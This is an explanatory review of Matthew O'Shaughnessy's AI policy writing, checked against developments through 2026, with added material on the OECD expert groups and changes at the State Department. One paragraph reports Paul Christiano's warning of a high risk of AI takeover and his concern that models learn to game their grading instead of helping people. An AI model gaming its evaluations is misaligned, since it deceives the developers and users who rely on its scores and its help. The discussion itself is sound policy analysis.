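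China has kept to vertical regulation. In 2023 the essay warned that this could produce a patchwork of expensive and poorly considered rules, but said the rules might also become building blocks for a broader law. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, counts more than half a dozen binding national regulations and still no comprehensive law like the EU's. He thinks the piecemeal method worked well because each regulation reused and improved earlier tools and left many details to technical standards. Regulators, who had only a crude understanding of the technology in 2022, also learned by meeting companies regularly, and by 2026 they enforced the rules more reasonably. Sheehan is assessing an argument he helped make, but his account gives a concrete reason why China avoided the worst of the patchwork.

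### The American mosaic

The United States fitted neither model well. On May 3, 2023, O'Shaughnessy and Hadrien Pouget, an associate fellow in the same Carnegie programme, published *Reconciling the U.S. Approach to AI*, which described American policy as a "mosaic" of narrow laws and actions by individual agencies (Pouget and O'Shaughnessy, 2023). Congress paid for research and for the government's own expertise, but avoided regulating how companies use AI. The White House issued guidance, most prominently President Biden's non-binding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. That left agencies to apply existing laws to AI, as the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission did when it examined the use of AI in hiring.

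Agencies that ignored the guidance faced little pressure. The White House budget office was itself more than a year late in issuing the instructions Congress had ordered in 2020 on government use of AI. Pouget and O'Shaughnessy also noted that agencies might delay on purpose because the next president could change course.

They thought a comprehensive federal law unlikely, and Congress still hasn't passed one. Colorado, California and New York have passed AI laws, making the country's mix of AI rules more complicated. Federal policy still depends on the president. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to test powerful new models thirty days before release.

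The article was less accurate about continuity between presidents. It noted that Biden had not repealed Trump's orders on AI and described considerable overlap between the two administrations despite their different rhetoric. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### "Democratic values"

American officials often say that AI should reflect democratic values, and in early 2023 O'Shaughnessy wrote several times about what this would involve. On January 24 he published *Building AI with "Democratic Values" Starts With Defining Our Own* in The Hill, a Washington political news outlet. He wrote on the same theme in April for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, and in May for Carnegie.

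*Challenges of Implementing AI With "Democratic Values"*, O'Shaughnessy's 2023 Lawfare article, took algorithmic transparency as a test case. Nearly everyone supports transparency, so he asked whom it is for and what it should achieve. The United States and China both require inventories of algorithms, and a politician could describe either one as transparency. The American inventory covers only the federal government's AI, but anyone can read it. China's covers companies, and much of it is for officials only, so it is likely to increase the state's power over those companies.

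O'Shaughnessy argued that even full public disclosure may achieve little, comparing it to an aircraft maker publishing its blueprints and expecting passengers to judge whether the plane is safe. Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools, one of the cases in his explainability paper, opens the tools' records to everyone, but he saw few signs that local civil society groups had the resources to examine them. He wanted governments to fund watchdogs that could, such as consumer protection agencies and civil rights offices.

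He was more hopeful about the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, under which a court could order a company to disclose information to someone suing over harm from its AI. This would have given the information to the people with the most reason to use it. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

The article's most difficult point is that people who support democratic values disagree about what democracy means. O'Shaughnessy found that one influential AI strategy document equated it with "limited government and individual liberty", while other accounts emphasise equal opportunity and fair access. People who hold these views will disagree about whether a regulator should stop a lender from using a biased algorithm. His questions make this disagreement easier to see but don't resolve it.

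### China's draft rules for chatbots

In April 2023 China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI such as chatbots. In *What a Chinese Regulation Proposal Reveals About AI and Democratic Values*, O'Shaughnessy (2023) observed that much of the draft could have come from a democratic government's wish list. The draft prohibited discrimination, restricted the profiling of users and gave people a way to complain when a chatbot infringed their privacy. It also required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values" and banned content that contributed to "subversion of state power".

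He concluded from this that principles such as fairness and privacy are not democratic in themselves. The results depend on who interprets them and who can challenge the interpretation. The draft was only about 2,300 Chinese characters long and left its key terms vague, so regulators could apply it much as they liked. He recommended that democratic governments disclose how their regulators use such discretion, and that international agreements let countries criticise one another's practices. He also pointed out that the draft applied only to companies. Rules that exempt the government leave out policing, surveillance and public services, which are among the most consequential uses of AI.

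His technical background is most visible in his discussion of accuracy. China's draft rules required generated content to be "true and accurate" and free of discrimination. No developer could guarantee this, because a language model learns statistical patterns from so much text that engineers have little hope of removing everything false or prejudiced. Enforcing the requirement literally would all but ban chatbots, while enforcing it loosely would let through some content that the government wanted to suppress.

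China chose the looser option in its final measures, published in July 2023, which were "significantly less restrictive", according to an update to Sheehan's paper. Companies are to take effective steps to improve accuracy, but they no longer have to ensure that all output is true. Sheehan reports that before releasing a model to the public, a company must ask it thousands of questions on sensitive subjects, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be "correct". This threshold allows for some wrong answers, in line with O'Shaughnessy's point that no one can guarantee every answer.

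Many Americans argued that regulating AI would let China take the lead. He also took China's proposal of strict rules as a sign that its government did not share this fear about regulation. The final text was softer, which weakens his reading somewhat because it suggests that Chinese regulators did worry about holding the industry back.

The experience of Chinese companies is better evidence. Sheehan writes that the testing rules slowed them at first. Some waited months for approval, and others gave up on generative AI and moved into industrial uses. In mid-2023 China's best models were far behind American ones, but by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model good enough to shake US technology stocks. Sheehan does not credit the rules for this. He thinks capital, research talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and that capital and computing power have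 since helped American companies regain some of their lead.

China's record shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still catch up, but it doesn't show how much faster its companies would have moved without the rules. O'Shaughnessy also argued that AI which spreads misinformation and discrimination would damage public trust and debate, and so weaken a democracy in the long run. China's success in building models is not evidence for or against this argument.

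## The superintelligence essay and the State Department, from September 2023

On September 14, 2023, O'Shaughnessy published what appears to be his last essay for Carnegie, *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*. In it, he turned from comparing existing rules to questioning whether companies were about to build superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that surpasses human abilities in virtually all domains. He wanted governments to concentrate on problems that AI was already causing.

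Politicians had begun to take the idea seriously. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had mentioned the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting company chiefs, and President Biden had described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The UK was about to host a global summit on AI safety. O'Shaughnessy noted that people often associate the word "safety" with fears of superintelligence, and that the organisers had not centred the summit on privacy, jobs or human rights.

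### Why he doubted superintelligence was near

O'Shaughnessy accepted that nobody could prove or rule out superintelligence, but he objected that predictions of it rested on assumptions that political leaders were poorly equipped to check.

The main assumption was that a recent trend would continue. Developers had greatly improved language models by training them on more data with more computing power. O'Shaughnessy expected small improvements to continue, but pointed out that many trends in machine learning had been short-lived. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the company might not start training its next model for "some time". O'Shaughnessy took this to mean that progress at the same pace would need new technical breakthroughs. Companies might also run out of good text to train on, or of investors willing to pay for more computing power.

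He thought the models had basic flaws too. They made up facts, answered simple questions unreliably and performed badly on anything unfamiliar. He wrote that many computer scientists believed provably reliable systems would require a new kind of machine learning, which might never arrive. He also warned against treating brilliance at some tasks as a step toward general intelligence. Text and image generators had astonished experts, but huge investments in self-driving cars had yet to pay off.

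O'Shaughnessy argued that people played the central role even in AI's most celebrated successes. He credited scientists with discoveries that others attributed to AI, because the scientists had reformulated old problems so that software could handle them. For instance, a researcher might turn the search for a faster way to do a calculation into a game that a program can play.

He saw AI as the latest stage in the use of mathematics and data, which had been growing for decades. Police forces, for example, were using crime-prediction software with well-known flaws long before ChatGPT. Errors are harder to find in a more complex model, but the questions about privacy, fairness and civil rights are the same.

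### The forecasts against the events of 2026

O'Shaughnessy's claim about scientists has held up least well. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The results cover fewer than a tenth of them, but a single prompt leaves scientists little room to recast a problem, which is the role O'Shaughnessy credited to them.

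Progress did not stall either, and it was not "incremental". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 on METR's tasks, which were largely software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on newer, harder tasks. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year.

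O'Shaughnessy may have been partly right that progress would require more than additional data and computing power. Since 2023 developers have added new training methods, such as rewarding a model for correct answers to problems that a computer can check. But he presented breakthroughs as too uncertain to count on, and useful ones came quickly.

His doubts about reliability and breadth have held up better. A model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half the time on tasks of that length, which is too often for anyone who needs a dependable result. Mathematics and software also suit AI unusually well because computers can check many of the answers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Leadership and emotional intelligence, which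 O'Shaughnessy expected to be especially hard to replicate, are open-ended. AI has therefore not yet surpassed people in virtually all domains, but several of his reasons for thinking this was far off have not held up.

### What remains of the policy argument

O'Shaughnessy wanted leaders to ask whether worries about superintelligence were diverting resources from existing problems, justifying policies with serious downsides, or excluding people from the debate. Some of these questions depend on his forecasts more than others do.

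His main example on resources was the voluntary commitments that the White House negotiated with leading AI companies in July 2023, which applied only to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Companies therefore promised little about the reliability of the products they were already bringing to market, even as many of them laid off the teams responsible for such issues. Altman had similarly proposed licences for future models in Congress and brushed off questions about privacy and copyright.

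This objection has weakened. Today's leading models are all more powerful than the best models of 2023, so a promise about such models now covers products that people use. O'Shaughnessy was right that officials have limited time and political capital, but he was wrong to expect that time spent on more powerful models would go to systems that companies "might never be able to build".

He gave two examples of policies with drawbacks. One was restricting China's access to advanced chips, which a belief in imminent superintelligence could push to extremes. The other was requiring a government licence to train an advanced model, which would make it hard for small companies and open-source developers to compete. He thought that measures aimed only at superintelligence were likely to bring "minimal benefits" to weigh against these drawbacks. The drawbacks still exist, but the size of the benefits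 depends on how likely a catastrophe is, and therefore on the forecasts.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks a catastrophe is quite likely. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026) quotes him telling an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. If he is right, a licence that delays a dangerous model does little harm compared with a catastrophe. His warning is one expert's judgement and does not establish the probability. It does show a gap in O'Shaughnessy's essay, which discusses at length how capable AI might become but hardly considers whether a capable model would do what its developers intended.

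O'Shaughnessy's argument about excluded voices holds up best. When governments treat AI as a security matter, they move decisions to bodies such as the National Security Council and the G7, a group of wealthy democracies. Civil rights groups and poorer countries have little say there, however fast AI improves. He also feared that the public would lose trust if governments neglected everyday economic harms. He cited a warning from Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, that mishandling AI's disruption could cause a political backlash like the one against globalisation.

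Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan support some of this, though they start from a different view of AI. They call it transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities. They urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. One can therefore share O'Shaughnessy's concern for institutions without accepting his view of AI as one more step in a long digital transformation.

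### His post at the State Department

O'Shaughnessy's OECD profile describes his State Department work as focused on "the human rights implications of emerging technologies". His bureau, DRL, promotes democracy, human rights and workers' rights abroad, and prepares the department's annual reports on human rights in other countries. Its work has included AI. At the 2024 Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting on internet policy, one of the bureau's deputy assistant secretaries moderated a session on how AI affects the human rights of marginalised groups, according to the transcript of IGF's *Human Rights Impacts of AI on Marginalized Populations* (2024).

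The undated profile lists an expert group on AI, data and privacy that the OECD set up in 2024, according to OECD's *AI, data governance and privacy* (2024), so the profile's current version must date from 2024 or later. This does not show when O'Shaughnessy started. His CV ends in February 2023, when he was still at Carnegie, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says only that he has left.

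None of these pages includes the name of the programme through which he joined the department. "Fellow" could refer to several programmes, and he had turned down one route into the federal government, the Presidential Management Fellowship, in 2022. They also don't show whether he still works there or where he went if he left. He is a different person from Matthew Graviss, the official in FedScoop's *Dr. Matthew Graviss*, who led the department's own use of AI and oversaw the launch of its chatbot.

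### The OECD expert groups

O'Shaughnessy's profile lists him as a government member of three groups in the OECD's network of AI experts. These groups advise the OECD but make no official decisions. Under the July 2024 terms of reference (OECD, 2024), governments and bodies representing business, trade unions, civil society and internet engineers nominate most of the experts. Each member country can nominate up to two members per group.

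The members are unpaid, and each group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks, so three groups would have taken up only a small part of O'Shaughnessy's working time. Membership lasts a year, can be renewed and is usually tied to a job, so the profile does not show that he still belongs to any of them.

#### AI incidents

The group on AI incidents helps countries record harm from AI in the same way. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, used its discussions to separate incidents from hazards. In an AI incident, the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of these harms:

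- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes a man from Atlanta who spent ten days in jail because facial recognition software wrongly linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. That was an incident, but if an officer had caught the mistake before the arrest, it would have been a near miss, which counts as a hazard.

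The definition is broad enough to include a company infringing copyright while training a model that no one has used yet. A simple count of incidents is therefore hard to interpret, since a copyright dispute and a wrongful arrest each add one. Perset and Aranda partly address this with separate categories for serious incidents and for disasters, which disrupt a whole community or society. They thank several American officials by name, but not O'Shaughnessy. He may have joined after the group finished this work, which it last discussed in February 2024.

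OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) then set out a standard form for reports. The OECD began with 88 possible criteria and kept 29. Seven are mandatory, including the type of harm, its severity and the AI system's connection to it. The OECD also runs a monitor that collects cases from the news. OECD's *AI Incidents* refers to an exponential increase in incidents, but acknowledges that the press and academic publications probably cover only a small fraction of them. Some of the increase may therefore come from journalists paying more attention to AI.

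#### Risk, accountability and privacy

The group on risk and accountability compares the many frameworks for managing AI risks and looks for ways to make them compatible, according to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*. The group has more than 100 members. Its work was the basis for the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which the OECD (2026) approved in January 2026.

The guidance is voluntary and covers the whole supply chain, from investors and chip makers to businesses that use AI. A bank that buys a lending model, for example, would first make someone responsible for its risks and look for ways it could harm applicants. It would then fix what it found, track the results, publish what it did and help compensate people it had harmed. The OECD considers existing frameworks weakest on compensation and other remedies, and on consulting the people affected.

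The third group brings together AI specialists and data protection regulators, who had worked separately at the OECD for years, according to the OECD's *AI, Data & Privacy*. The two communities use some of the same words differently, including "fairness", "transparency" and "explainability". O'Shaughnessy had run into a similar problem in his research on explainability, where the usefulness of an explanation depended on the law and on who would read it.

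### The department's guidance on AI and human rights

The U.S. Department of State's Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy issued the *Risk Management Profile for Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* on July 25, 2024. It is useful background to O'Shaughnessy's field, but no known source credits him with any of it, and he worked in a different part of the department.

The profile is non-binding advice for governments, companies and other organisations. It adapts a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement and standards agency. The framework divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Suppose a welfare agency wants software to decide who receives benefits:

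| Function | What the agency might do |
|---|---|
| Govern | Publish a policy on AI and human rights, and train its staff to detect bias |
| Map | Consult people who claim benefits, and consider whether a method without AI would be less risky |
| Measure | Track errors and their effects on different groups |
| Manage | Disclose serious errors, and open an office where people can seek redress |

The advice to consider methods without AI is among the most practical, because an agency can follow it before spending any money. Other parts are too vague to test, such as the suggested requirement for developers that "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". The profile also warns against acting on the outputs of black-box systems without an explanation. O'Shaughnessy had researched this subject, but so many people shared the concern by 2024 that the warning is not evidence of his involvement.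 By September 2025, the U.S. Department of State had the profile on its archive site for 2021–2025.

### Changes at DRL and in US diplomacy on AI

The Trump administration reorganised DRL in 2025, closing the office that handled human rights issues spanning many countries and laying off much of the bureau's staff in July. DRL still exists. Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary Barnes on Human Rights, Democracy, and Labor* (2026), a page for a March 2026 event, names Riley Barnes as the bureau's head and says that Secretary of State Marco Rubio often emphasises "freedom" and "liberty" over traditional definitions of human rights.

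The bureau's priorities also changed. A former DRL contractor recalls in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's State Department Wants to Use Tech Policy to Remake Europe* that the new administration immediately shifted the bureau's focus from its traditional work on elections and human rights to Western Europe. The administration was hostile to the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It is unknown how these changes affected O'Shaughnessy's fellowship.

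American policy on international AI rules has moved in the same direction. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation, adopted the first international treaty on AI. The United States was one of 11 non-member states that helped draft it, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration criticised many international efforts for promoting "burdensome regulations" and cultural agendas at odds with American values. It also objected to Chinese companies' influence on standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

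In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He was more open to working with other countries on cybersecurity, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, though the administration had not decided how, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*.

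Helberg's examples do not include discrimination or privacy. O'Shaughnessy had warned in 2023 that a focus on security would push such issues aside, but he expected fear of superintelligence to be the cause. The administration instead cited American technological dominance, distrust of international bodies and opposition to regulation.
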